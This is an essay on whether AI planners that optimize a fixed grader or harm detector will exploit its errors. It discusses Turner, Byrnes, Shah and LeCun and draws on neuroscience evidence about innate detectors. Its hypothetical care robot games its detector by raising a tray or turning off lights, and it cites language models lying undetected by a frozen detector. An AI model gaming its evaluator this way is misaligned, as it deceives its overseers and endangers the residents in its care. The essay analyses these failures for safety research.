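Turner's usual example is an AI that is supposed to make diamonds. One part, the actor, proposes plans, and another, the grader, predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce. Suppose training works perfectly and the actor's only goal is a high prediction. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (December 2022), Turner points out that this actor makes diamonds only as long as that is the best way to get a high number. If some plan would make the grader predict ten million diamonds without producing any, the actor prefers that plan. The same holds if the grader rates flower planting or the safety of residents, so such an actor has a reason to look for errors in any grader.

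An actor can exploit a grader's errors without tampering with it, even when the grader is a mathematical function that the actor has no means of changing. Schmidhuber's agent scores imagined futures with its present reward function, so it has no reason to alter that function, but it would still choose a future that the function overrates.

Turner's next premise is that nobody will build a grader without such errors. He is 95 percent confident that any objective of this kind has inputs that score well for reasons unrelated to what its designers wanted. One reason is that the number of plans grows exponentially with their length. A robot with 10 possible movements at each step has 10¹⁰⁰ plans of 100 steps. He also assumes that the searcher is superintelligent and that real-world concepts have no sharp definitions. As evidence, he notes that researchers have tried and failed to find a safe objective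 for making diamonds, protecting people or even moving a strawberry onto a plate. Because they failed on the simple tasks too, he blames the use of a grader, not the complexity of human values.

That inference is weaker than it seems, because the searcher imagined in these tasks is also far more intelligent than the people who wrote the objective. The failures are poor evidence about a robot that has one second to compare routes down a corridor. Turner accepts that the problem comes in degrees. When he chooses among three research projects, a bad mood may make him misjudge one, but he doesn't expect the mistake to be fatal.

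He concludes that designers should abandon this design rather than strengthen the grader. One part of the system uses its computing power to fool the grader while another uses it to avoid being fooled, which he compares to a toaster with a small refrigerator inside. Adding graders or making them more intelligent prolongs the contest. He also doubts quantilizers, because it's unclear which base distribution would make good plans common. This objection is serious for a system that has to invent things, but less so for the care robot, whose designers can record the trips that nurses make.

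A flaw in a design is a reason to abandon it only if another design works better. Turner explains his alternative with a story about two children.

### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. The boy is "evaluation-child" if she makes him care about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well, and "value-child" if she makes him care directly about working hard and behaving well.

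At first, the two boys act alike. Evaluation-child chooses plans by how highly his mental model of his mother rates them. As he gets smarter, he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher, and that his model of her gives higher ratings to plans for spending time near the teacher. He starts working less and hanging around the gym. Much later, he discovers that drawing certain scribbles on a blackboard, with his head tilted at a certain angle, gets a rating of ten million from the model, while a good day's work gets an 8 or a 9.

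Value-child has no reason to draw the scribbles, because drawing them isn't working hard. When his friends start talking about a video game before class, he predicts that he would daydream through the lesson, so he makes an excuse and walks away. He compares plans and chooses the one that seems best, but he is looking for a way to pay attention in class, whereas evaluation-child is looking for a high rating.

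In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, also from 2022, Turner describes values as learned influences on decisions. Somebody who values candy has many small habits, such as reaching for candy when they see it, planning to get some when hungry, and salivating at the word. If they stopped salivating, they would still value candy. Turner concludes that values can be imperfect without doing harm, because they guide the person's search for plans, and the person doesn't search for whatever would activate those values most strongly. Errors are more dangerous in a grader whose ratings an agent tries to maximize, because if the search covers enough plans, a single plan with a badly inflated rating can determine what the agent does.

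Value-child can still make mistakes. The commenter tailcalled suggested that value-child might read about brain surgery, decide that it would make him more hardworking, ask a friend to operate, and die. Turner agreed that this could happen, but he claims that value-child runs into fewer such errors because he doesn't seek them out. An agent that can think about its own thinking would actively avoid them. If it wants diamonds, it can predict that searching for plans that fool its own judgment will produce few diamonds, so it spends the time improving its methods of making them.

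### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes's case against LeCun's intrinsic cost also rests on search finding errors, but he disagreed with Turner about the cause. In the comments on Turner's post, he blamed only graders that are simple, never change, can't take into account whether a plan seems sketchy, and face a huge range of possible plans. He added that values aren't the only things that tolerate small losses. A grader that compares each plan with a billion stored patterns and averages their grades would also tolerate losing a few patterns.

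An immutable harm detector meets most of Byrnes's conditions. By design, nobody updates it, and it scores predicted states, so it can't react when the planner arrives at a plan in a suspicious way. The only condition it may not meet is simplicity, because a learned network can store many patterns.

Byrnes also questioned who decides what counts as an error. Suppose a programmer gives an AI the value "diamonds," and the AI's concept of a diamond differs a little from hers. When the AI finds something that fits its concept but not hers, she sees an exploit, but by its own standards it has found a clever way to make lots of diamonds. This conflict is inside the system when there is a separate grader, but it is easier to overlook with instilled values because it is between the system and the programmer. A care robot that had learned to value "residents staying upright" might strap the woman to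 her walking frame even though no part of the robot had fooled another.

Turner blamed the disagreement about graders on his own unclear writing and added a clarification. If he thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, he is using a grader but isn't a grader optimizer. He would be one if his only goal in life were to find the plan that he would rate as most fun. This narrower claim answers Byrnes's objection about graders but not the one about mismatched concepts, which Turner addresses separately in the post. He says that a child who likes mocha when the parent likes latte isn't searching for errors in the parent's taste. An AI that wants paperclips may be disastrous for people who want love, but the disaster doesn't come from a search that inflated an error. The difference would hardly matter to the people harmed, but it would matter to an engineer,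 because a stronger detector doesn't help if the robot has learned the wrong value.

Byrnes thought that Turner had also conflated two claims. The first is that an agent chooses plans because some internal evaluation rates them highly, which is true of anybody who does what they feel motivated to do. The second is that an agent thinks about its own evaluation and does whatever would raise it, like a hedonist whose goal is to feel good. Turner replied that he had no objection to an internal evaluation that picks plans. In a later comment, he still considered his argument a useful insight into how agents think, and suggested that it might eventually apply to language models trained or prompted to pursue goals.

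### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that Turner had compared a flawed grader with flawless values. He argued that, whatever an AI's internal design, some process must select its plans very strongly if they are to be useful, and almost every proposal relies on people for information about which plans are good. If that information is passed on imperfectly, the process selects for something slightly different. An agent with a grader may find a plan that the grader overrates, and an agent with instilled values may have learned the wrong ones. Instead of value-child, the mother might get a boy who values difficult work for its own sake, enrolls in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades.

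Shah gave two examples of how this could happen in training. In one, the AI holds a picture of diamonds in front of its camera, the trainer thinks the diamonds are real and rewards it, and the AI comes to value pictures of diamonds. In the other, the trainer rewards plans that began with the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks," and years later the AI fills the universe with quartz.

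Turner answered that values don't have to be exactly right. Many people have truly loved their mothers, though not all in the same way. He also thought his life would turn out much the same if he had a value that took over his decisions whenever somebody showed him a particular QR code. Shah replied that he had never said values must be perfect, and that a grader only has to be good enough that the agent using it can't exploit its errors. The value he was worried about, pictures of diamonds, also differs from a missing habit like the salivating because it directs all of the AI's intelligence at the wrong thing.

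Shah thought a good grader could avoid several of the failures Turner described. A grader given only a plan to synthesize a certain DNA sequence and release it into a pond can't judge the plan, but a grader with access to the AI's reasoning would be able to identify what the sequence is for. A good grader would also reject plans that make the AI much more intelligent without improving the grader to match. LeCun's module can't be improved in this way because it is fixed.

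The two then argued about a short program Turner had written to sketch how a value-driven agent might plan. The program starts with an empty plan. A learned generator proposes five changes, and the program accepts the first one that leads to more predicted diamonds. It repeats this until no change improves the plan. To Shah, this looked like an ordinary planner with a grader, because the loop only raises the output of a diamond evaluator.

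Turner gave two answers. The first was that improving a rating step by step is different from finding the plan with the highest possible rating. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, lowers the error at each step but doesn't reliably find the lowest possible error. The second was that the plans an agent's generator proposes depend on what the agent's training rewarded. If training rewarded diamonds, the generator proposes ways to make diamonds. If training rewarded a high reading from a diamond grader, the generator might propose studying the grader. Similarly, an animal welfare activist and a businessman think of different plans before they rate any.

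Turner admitted that he had no precise definition separating his program from a grader optimizer. Shah accepted the point about generators but said that it moved the argument elsewhere. If an agent's safety depends on what its training rewarded, then Turner has to show that the right training is easier to arrange than a good grader, and his posts had mostly described how the finished agent thinks. Turner then guessed how hard each of them considered the two approaches:

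| Task | Turner's view | Shah's view, as Turner guessed it |
|---|---|---|
| Make an agent that optimizes a grader | Very, very hard | Hard |
| Get good results from that agent | Extremely hard | Very hard |
| Make an agent with the intended values | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Get good results from that agent | Hard | Hard |

Shah didn't think this settled the question. He said he still had no coherent concept of a grader optimizer that included an agent seeking a person's approval but excluded Turner's program.

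Part of the difference between the designs comes from the amount of search rather than from motives. Twenty rounds of Turner's program would compare at most 100 plans. If the plans are all harmful and independent, and a detector misjudges 1 harmful plan in 10,000, the chance that at least one gets through is about 1 percent. For a cross-entropy planner that scores 9,000 such plans, the chance is about 59 percent. But Shah warned that a short list isn't safe in itself, because the plans aren't drawn at random. Five proposals from a generator that has learned the detector's weak points could be worse than 9,000 random ones.

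### LeCun's planner as a grader optimizer

LeCun's actor only changes the planned actions until the predicted cost stops falling. It therefore mainly optimizes the cost module's output, which fits Turner's definition of grader optimization. One commenter on Turner's work thought this kind of planning is sometimes unavoidable, because an agent that can neither copy existing behavior nor practice extensively by playing against itself has to plan with a world model, guided only by a learned score.

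The planner rates imagined corridors, not imagined readings of its own detector. It therefore isn't a hedonist in Byrnes's sense, and it has no use for a delusion box if its world model keeps track of the woman. But it can exploit the detector without having any goal that concerns the detector.

Suppose the robot's draft plan for the doorway has h = 0.40, and the planner considers two small changes. Slowing down makes a fall less likely and lowers h by 0.05, but adds 0.1 minutes, so C falls by 0.4. Raising the medicine tray a little lowers h by 0.08 and adds no time, so C falls by 0.8. The tray has no effect on whether the woman falls. Raising it lowers h only because the raised trays in the training recordings all happened to be in rooms with calm, seated residents. The planner makes both changes, but it changes the tray more because that lowers C faster. If raising the tray further brings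 h close to zero, the robot no longer has any reason to slow down.

The calculation gives the planner two slopes but doesn't show which one reflects safety. A person trying to keep the woman from falling would ignore the tray because it has nothing to do with her balance. The robot's objective contains no term for her balance except the detector's output.

Turner's strongest claims concern a search over every possible plan, and LeCun's planner examines only a tiny share of them. It looks a limited distance ahead and usually starts from an earlier plan, so it could miss the trick with the tray. How far Turner's argument applies to a robot therefore depends on how long the robot searches and where its search starts. Pham and Bera's planner is already closer to Turner's program, since it takes its first draft from a network trained on demonstrations and makes a few small improvements.

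### The critic as a source of values

Beyond the last simulated state, the robot relies on the critic, so many of its choices may depend mainly on predictions learned from experience.

Suppose the robot has parked 40 times with its charging cable across the corridor, and twice a resident tripped within the hour, each time producing a harm cost of 9.5. The critic learns that a cable across the corridor leads to an average future cost of 2 × 9.5 / 40, or about 0.5. From then on, the robot will spend up to half a minute moving the cable out of the way. It learned to do this from experience, without an engineer writing a rule about cables, which resembles the way Turner thinks people acquire values. It also resembles his view of training. In his December post, he compares a training signal to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the finished statue.

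The critic doesn't turn the robot into value-child, however, because the planner also searches for plans that the critic rates well. It will favor a plan that the critic overrates just as it will favor one whose harm the detector misses. The critic is learned much as Turner's values are, but the planner uses it as a grader.

The critic also learns only from the detector's readings, never from the falls themselves. While the detector recognizes every fall, a critic trained on readings receives the same numbers as one trained on falls. The numbers differ once the planner discovers the tray, because the robot's memory then contains pushes with a raised tray and a harm cost of 1.0 instead of 9.5. The critic learns that a raised tray near a resident leads to low costs, and the robot begins to prefer raised trays even in plans that reach beyond what it can simulate. A single exploit has then become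 something like a value, which is the kind of error in instilling values that Shah had warned about.

A designer could move the robot closer to Turner's proposal by using the fixed objective only during training. The robot's reactive policy, which maps a perceived state directly to an action, would then make the decisions, and no search would look for gaps in the detector at the doorway. But training also selects for undetected harm. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, the trained language models didn't search when they answered, yet some of them lied in ways that the frozen detector missed. Turner says his argument concerns how a trained agent makes decisions, not the use of a grader in training, so these results don't contradict him, but they do support Shah's point that a wrong signal can do its damage earlier. The designer would also lose the feature LeCun values most, a guardrail that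 scores every plan before the robot acts on it.

### Guarding the detector or exploiting it

Turner expects an agent with real values to protect its own judgment. In a comment that Turner discusses in the post on nonrobust values, Vivek Hebbar suggested how this could work for an agent that does have an evaluator. The agent uses its evaluator to rate the plan "search widely and choose whatever the evaluator rates highest." Since the agent knows its evaluator makes mistakes, it predicts this plan would turn out badly, and the evaluator gives the plan a low rating.

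The care robot could do the same even though its detector misjudges the push that the planner selects, because the detector may still recognize an ordinary fall once the woman is on the floor. Suppose the robot can choose between a short and a long search before each trip. The long search finds routes that are half a minute faster on average, but in the robot's experience 1 in 10 of those trips ends with a resident on the floor. A recognized fall raises the harm term from 0.2 to 9.5, so the expected added harm is 0.1 × 9.3 = 0.93, which is more than the half minute saved. The robot therefore chooses the short search, which protects it against detector errors that it couldn't identify individually.

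This protection depends on the weight in the formula. If only 1 trip in 50 ends in a fall, the expected harm is 0.19, and the robot accepts the falls to save time. With a weight of 100 instead of 10, the expected harm would be 1.86 and the robot would choose the short search again. The protection also requires the robot to notice the falls, connect them with the length of its search, and treat that length as something it can choose. LeCun's configurator could choose the length, but he leaves open how the configurator learns. The world model and the critic would have to learn to notice the falls and connect them with the length, so fixing the objective doesn't provide this protection.

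The same learning could lead the robot to exploit the detector. Suppose the detector misses more in the dark, so that an average trip adds 0.2 to the recorded harm cost with the lights off and 0.4 with them on. The critic then learns to predict lower costs in dark corridors, and the robot will switch off the lights whenever this takes less than 12 seconds, even though it has no goal about its own readings. Byrnes sees obvious reasons why an agent that plans with a model and learns from rewards might also come to care about its evaluation itself, though he doesn't think this is inevitable.

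One commenter on Turner's post expects even value-child to end up optimizing a function. In the commenter's example, he spends a pandemic on a tropical island with an indulgent grandmother and only recorded lessons. His school habits no longer fit, so to get anything done he has to adopt "work hard" as an explicit goal and plan for it. The commenter thinks a superintelligent AI would do this with all its values, combine them into a single function and then exploit that function's flaws. Another commenter replied that the conversion would be difficult and dangerous for the AI too, though probably less so than for people, so the AI would have a reason not to attempt it. LeCun's agent doesn't have this choice, because its designers give it an explicit function from the start.

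Byrnes has since worked on what the function should contain. One option in his December 2025 posts is a reward that also depends on what the agent is thinking. A fixed module of this type could add a penalty when the planner raises the tray only to lower h, even if the push itself looks harmless. The module would need another learned detector to recognize, from the planner's internal activity, when the planner is searching for a loophole. The planner would then be minimizing that detector's output as well.

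## Innate detectors in animals and people

LeCun and Byrnes draw opposite conclusions about fixed objectives, but both refer to the brain. LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to the amygdala, a brain structure involved in fear. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes says he often argues that kind, brain-like AI is probably possible because people are sometimes kind. Evolution has produced many agents with innate drives and changing knowledge, so their mistakes are evidence about LeCun's design.

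### A steering part and a learning part

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning part, which includes the cortex and the cerebellum, makes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume. Its connections start out more or less random and are shaped by experience. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, contains drives and reflexes that the genome specifies. It sends reward signals to the learning part. Because these signals differ between species, a squirrel learns to bury nuts and a person learns to gain status, even though their cortexes may learn in similar ways. In LeCun's design, the intrinsic cost corresponds to the steering part, and the world model and critic correspond to the learning part. LeCun himself compares the intrinsic cost to the amygdala, which doesn't fit this division because Byrnes counts the amygdala as part of the learning system.

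*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) supports the division with recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sort neurons into types by their active genes. The cortex and cerebellum contain most of the neurons but largely repeat the same few types. The hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety, and many of their types occur in only one small area. Chen and Macosko's explanation is that the cortex and cerebellum form a general learning system, which evolution can enlarge by copying a unit, while the hypothalamus and brainstem are collections of special-purpose circuits. Swallowing, for example, requires a circuit that activates dozens of muscles in the right order and coordinates them with breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway.

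Their article is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed. They credit Byrnes with the idea and with help during the writing, so the article isn't independent support for his theory. The atlases are independent, but a difference in cell types doesn't prove that one region learns and another doesn't. Stimulation experiments give more direct evidence about drives. In rodents, activating particular groups of cells in the steering part can cause thirst, itch or nausea. People have felt despair or shame during stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus.

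The steering part can also change. Chen and Macosko note that puberty, body fat and social dominance alter the strength of competing drives. They compare this to updating a variable in a program rather than retraining a network. In LeCun's design, the configurator makes a similar change when it adjusts the weights u₁ to uₖ without changing the terms.

The brain is less helpful as a model for a harm detector. Byrnes points out that the steering part has no direct access to learned concepts. It can trigger the production of digestive enzymes during a meal, but a concept like debt exists only in the learning part. Harm to another person seems more like debt, since recognizing it can require knowing what a pill does or how somebody feels. Most people find the pain of others unpleasant, so some mechanism must connect the learned concept to an innate drive. Byrnes considers how this works an open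 problem. The brain therefore shows that a drive against harm is possible, but engineers can't yet copy the mechanism.

### Whether innate detectors have their own senses

Byrnes argues that the steering part needs its own sensory processing. A mouse flees when a dark shape expands above it, because the shape may be a bird of prey. This reaction uses a circuit in the brainstem. Evolution couldn't have wired it to particular neurons in the visual cortex, because learning determines which neurons there come to represent dark shapes. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* likewise describes the superior colliculus, a visual area in the midbrain, as a mostly innate system that serves the steering part. Taste and smell have similar duplicate pathways. Byrnes would build two sensory systems into an AI as well. Freezing a harm detector together with its own encoder would do this.

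Research on monkeys suggested that such a pathway might exist for faces. Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014), in *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, found that neurons in the superior colliculus responded fastest to a simple pattern of three dark blobs on a bright oval. Le, Le and colleagues (2020), in *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection Is Embedded in the Monkey Superior Colliculus*, tested whether this area contains an innate face detector.

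Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, examined where the signal comes from. They recorded from 222 neurons in the superior colliculus of two adult macaques as the animals viewed pictures of faces, bodies, hands, fruit and vegetables, and manufactured objects. Within 50 milliseconds, the neurons responded more strongly to faces, and a classifier that read their activity could tell faces from other pictures about 80 percent of the time. The face areas of the cortex take 80 to 100 milliseconds to respond. The researchers then temporarily silenced the relay that carries signals from the eyes to the visual cortex. Nearly all visual responses disappeared in the 114 neurons they tested, whereas the response to faces should have survived if the superior colliculus received its information about faces directly from the eyes.

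This is evidence against an entirely separate pathway in adult macaques, but it doesn't show whether the detector is innate, because the monkeys had seen faces all their lives. A scientist quoted in The Transmitter's *Newly found circuit through visual cortex powers first look at faces* said that the same finding in newborn monkeys would settle the debate about development. Mice may also be different, since their visual cortex contributes less to vision.

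Yu and colleagues also built a model of the first stage of the visual cortex, using filters that respond to edges of different sizes and angles. A classifier using these filters' outputs separated faces from other pictures about as well as the neurons had. So an innate detector might be able to get its input from an early stage of the cortex, if what that stage represents hardly changes. An engineer could copy this design by freezing only the first layers of the encoder and attaching the fixed detector there. This would take less compute than a second encoder, but would work only for concepts simple enough to recognize from edges, as a face seems to be.

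### Gull chicks and beer bottles

Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at a parent's bill, which is yellow with a red patch near the tip. In 1950, Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck showed newly hatched chicks various models and counted the pecks. A thin red rod with three white bands near its end drew about a quarter more pecks than an accurate model of a gull's head. Biologists call the rod a supernormal stimulus, meaning an artificial stimulus that produces a stronger response than the natural one.

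Real bills vary only a little in color and width. If a chick's response grows with redness, thinness and contrast, the response will work well in every nest, even if it keeps growing for objects thinner and redder than any bill. Natural selection did not correct this, because no chick met such an object until Tinbergen and Perdeck made one.

Another of Tinbergen's gull experiments, which compared patches of different colors on a yellow bill, is less solid than textbooks suggest. People often cite it as showing that chicks prefer red, but according to *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009), the chicks in the original data pecked more at a black patch. Tinbergen later attributed this to having shown the model with the red patch more often than the others, and he adjusted his figures. Machteld (2013), a former student of ten Cate, writes that Tinbergen left the original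 data sheets and models behind when he moved from Leiden to Oxford.

Ten Cate and colleagues repeated the experiment with replicas of the models. When they showed the red patch more often than the others, the chicks lost interest in it faster, and it wasn't their favorite. When they showed every model equally often, the red patch ranked first and the others kept their order. Tinbergen's correction was therefore about right, although he later described an experiment he had never carried out. The reassessment doesn't cover the red rod. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, Hailman studied another species and found that a normal bill drew significantly more pecks than a rounded or very short one, but not significantly more than an extremely long and thin one.

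In one extreme example, Gwynne and Rentz (1983) reported in *Beetles on the Bottle* that male Australian jewel beetles tried to mate with beer bottles. They suggested that the males were attracted by the color of the glass and by its small bumps, which reflected light much as the beetles' pitted surface does. According to KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), they placed four bottles on open ground, and two attracted beetles within half an hour. Six males mounted the bottles, and none left until the researchers removed it. Another male stayed on a bottle while ants bit his genitals. National Geographic's *Jewel beetle's misplaced affection has deadly consequences* explains that females are larger than males and can't fly, so a large, shiny object on the ground was probably a good sign of a mate before people started throwing away bottles.

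Nobody searched for a way to fool the beetles. Brewers hadn't designed the bottles to attract insects, and the bottles were out of distribution, like a resident wrapped in a foil blanket. Tinbergen and Perdeck did search, but only through a small set of physical models. Neither case is much evidence of what a thorough search could find.

### Searching for what excites a neuron

In 2019, two groups of neuroscientists ran such searches on monkeys. For *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network Reveals Coding Principles and Neuronal Preferences*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues recorded from neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of macaques, an area that responds to complex shapes such as faces and objects. A neural network turned lists of 4,096 numbers into pictures, and a genetic algorithm searched for the lists that made a neuron fire most.

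1. Show the monkey 40 random textures and record how strongly the neuron fires for each.
2. Keep the ten lists whose pictures produced the strongest responses.
3. Make 30 new lists by combining and slightly altering the old ones, with the better lists contributing more.
4. Turn the lists into pictures, show them to the monkey and repeat, for up to 250 rounds.

A full run tested up to 10,000 pictures in one to three hours, about as many candidates as the cross-entropy planners compare for one plan. The final pictures often made the neurons fire more than any natural image the researchers showed. Some resembled animals or people the monkeys knew, and others had no obvious meaning. The network that drew the pictures had learned to reconstruct photographs, so it couldn't produce every possible picture. The neurons may respond even more strongly to pictures it couldn't draw.

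In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo recorded from an earlier visual area, V4, in three macaques and fitted an artificial network to predict how strongly each recording site would respond to a picture. They used the network's gradients to change pictures pixel by pixel to raise the predicted response, then showed the results to the monkeys. The new pictures typically raised a site's firing rate to about 40 percent above its highest rate for natural images. The researchers also tried to increase activity at one site while keeping it low at others nearby, but only partly succeeded. Although the network only approximated the brain, pictures made to fool it also worked on the real neurons at many, but not all, sites.

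These experiments concern neurons in the learning part of the brain, and a monkey whose neuron fires strongly at an odd texture doesn't necessarily think it sees a face. The results do show that search can push individual biological detectors beyond their natural range.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues altered photographs so that artificial networks misclassified them, then showed people two altered versions of the same photograph. For example, one version might be altered to make networks classify it as a cat, and people chose which version looked more like a cat, with no time limit. They chose the expected version more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 of its 255 levels of brightness. The researchers think that people and networks respond to the same subtle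 statistical patterns in natural images.

The effect was small, and the task forced people to choose between two pictures that looked the same. The same kind of change can make a network confidently label an elephant as a clock. People are evidently much harder to fool, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The researchers designed the changes to fool artificial networks, since nobody can calculate gradients through a person's brain the way LeCun's planner can through its own harm detector.

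### Crude detectors that train better ones

An innate detector doesn't have to be accurate if its job is to help a better one develop. *Face detection mechanisms* (Kobylkov and Vallortigara, 2024) reviews evidence that within minutes of birth, babies prefer to look at three dark spots arranged like two eyes above a mouth. Newly hatched chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face have the same preference.

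In a widely cited theory by John Morton and Mark Johnson, this crude detector turns the baby's eyes toward faces, which gives the cortex many examples to learn from. The cortex then develops its own, more detailed face recognition, and the original preference fades over the first months. By five months, babies are more interested in moving faces with fine detail. *Adults' Awareness of Faces Follows Newborns' Looking Preferences* considers whether the crude detector instead survives in adults and still helps them notice faces.

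Monkeys that grew up without seeing faces didn't develop the usual face areas in the cortex, which supports the claim that the cortex needs examples. They also weren't interested in faces, and some researchers take this as evidence that the preference for faces isn't innate. Kobylkov and Vallortigara reply that long deprivation may have disrupted normal development. In young chicks that had never seen a face, they found neurons that responded strongly to the face pattern and much less when it was upside down. Others think that general features of vision explain the preference, such as a bias toward patterns with more detail at the top, but Kobylkov and Vallortigara argue that no single feature of this kind is enough.

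Richard Krauzlis, who worked on the macaque study, suggests in the National Eye Institute's *NIH researchers discover new face-detecting brain circuit* that the early circuit may drive the development of advanced face recognition. His evidence is indirect because the study used adult animals.

Imprinting works in a similar way. A chick or gosling follows a conspicuous moving object it sees soon after hatching, learns what the object looks like, and stays with it. The object is nearly always its mother, so a crude rule is enough. The rule fails when somebody changes what the bird sees first, as when goslings followed Konrad Lorenz instead of a goose.

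An engineer could use a crude detector to train a care robot in the same way. Suppose a fixed alarm goes off when a microphone picks up a thud followed by a cry. It responds to 60 percent of falls and 5 percent of ordinary moments. A network learns to predict the alarm from camera images. If the alarm's mistakes are unrelated to how a scene looks, the network can't predict them individually, so it learns the average rates and outputs 0.60 for scenes that look like falls and 0.05 for the rest. With a threshold of 0.3, it could recognize silent falls that the alarm misses.

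This fails if the alarm's mistakes follow a pattern the network can detect. Suppose some residents can't cry out after a stroke, and the network can recognize them. The alarm almost never goes off when they fall, so the network learns to output about 0.05 for their falls too. A learned detector can correct its teacher's random errors, but it copies the systematic ones. Evolution can rely on parents being in the nest, but a care home would have to make sure that the robot's early training included the residents whose injuries the alarm misses.

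### Codes that drift in the cortex

Representation drift is also a problem in the brain. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*, recorded the same neurons over several weeks while mice ran through a virtual maze. The mice kept performing well, but many neurons that were active at one point in the maze later became active at another or stopped being active during the task.

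In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (2021), Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues reported a larger change in the area of the mouse cortex that processes smells. They trained a linear classifier on the first day's neural activity to distinguish odors. After 32 days, its accuracy was close to chance. Like the frozen probes on updated language models, the classifier stayed fixed while the representation changed, but it did worse than most of those probes. Drift was slower for odors that the mice smelled every day. Continuing to train a robot's encoder on recordings of known falls might similarly slow its drift.

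Using recordings from the maze experiment, Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) found in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* that a fixed readout got steadily worse, but that small, continual adjustments to its connections could keep it accurate. They calculated that real synapses could make changes of this size. The brain may therefore keep behavior stable despite drift by letting the readout learn. LeCun's rule doesn't allow this for the intrinsic cost.

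This supports Byrnes's argument that a hardwired reaction can't depend on learned codes unless those codes are unusually stable, as some may be. Marks and Goard (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, found that responses in mice drifted much more for natural films than for simple moving stripes. If the same is true of macaques, the edge-sensitive neurons that seem to supply the superior colliculus might be stable enough for an innate face detector. A harm detector would need neurons that represent a whole scene, and those probably wouldn't be stable enough.

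### Whether human decency supports the design

People have drives that learning barely changes, and most people don't hurt others even though they keep learning all their lives. This suggests that an agent with a fixed objective can be safe. Byrnes agrees that a kind, brain-like AI is probably possible in principle, but he doesn't find the argument conclusive. Becoming a kind person may require growing up with a human body, among other people and at human speed, and engineers can't easily reproduce those conditions.

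The design of the drives matters as well. Byrnes notes that sociopaths feel hunger, pain and curiosity, but that kind treatment doesn't make them kind in return. If decency depends on particular social drives, and nobody knows how the brain implements them, their presence in most people is little reassurance that drives invented by an engineer would produce decency. LeCun's suggestions, such as finding praise rewarding, may differ from the human versions in important ways.

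People also search weakly. Someone deciding how to get past a woman in a doorway might consider five options, while a cross-entropy planner scores thousands. The person is therefore much less likely to come across a harmful option that seems harmless. A person also can't calculate how each hand movement would change an innate drive's output. Human behavior is therefore a poor test of how well fixed detectors hold up under a strong search.

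People don't spend their lives trying to maximize the output of a drive, which is the behavior Turner warns against. Byrnes remarks that he isn't trying to get heroin, although it would presumably score very high on some of his drives. People can predict that a pleasure will ruin other things they care about. LeCun's planner can take such damage into account only if the damage also raises its predicted cost.

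Even so, people have found many errors in their own drives. Chen and Macosko list processed sugar, addictive drugs, sedentary entertainment and social media, which exploit drives that evolved to make people eat, rest and seek approval. In *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, Leventov adds pornography, online dating, cults and destructive ideologies, and he concludes that the problem of unfamiliar inputs is unsolved in people too. The sweetness receptor and the desire for approval still work as they always have, but they now respond to products that didn't exist when they evolved.

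Companies do much of this searching. A food company can test hundreds of recipes and keep the ones people eat most of, and a social media company can test thousands of versions of a feed. Ponce and colleagues ran a similar search, using a neuron's firing rate instead of sales or viewing time. The companies' results are a better guide to LeCun's design than the everyday behavior of individuals, because the search is larger and aims directly at a measure of the drive's response. But a person can refuse to buy a product, and the company can't read the person's drives directly. The robot's planner has direct access to the detector, and its plan doesn't have to pass a check by any other part of the robot.

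Leventov doubts that individuals can easily protect themselves against this, so he looks to laws and better incentives for companies. A care home could similarly limit what its robot can do, for example by capping its speed near residents, whatever its detector outputs.

Medicine can also change the drives. Chen and Macosko point to GLP-1 drugs, which doctors have begun to use against addiction. These drugs act on hundreds of groups of cells in the steering part and on the learning part, and can reduce both craving and the pleasure of using an addictive drug. So people can correct an innate drive that no longer suits their surroundings. LeCun's rule against outside modification would forbid the equivalent treatment for a robot, unless its designers replaced the whole module.
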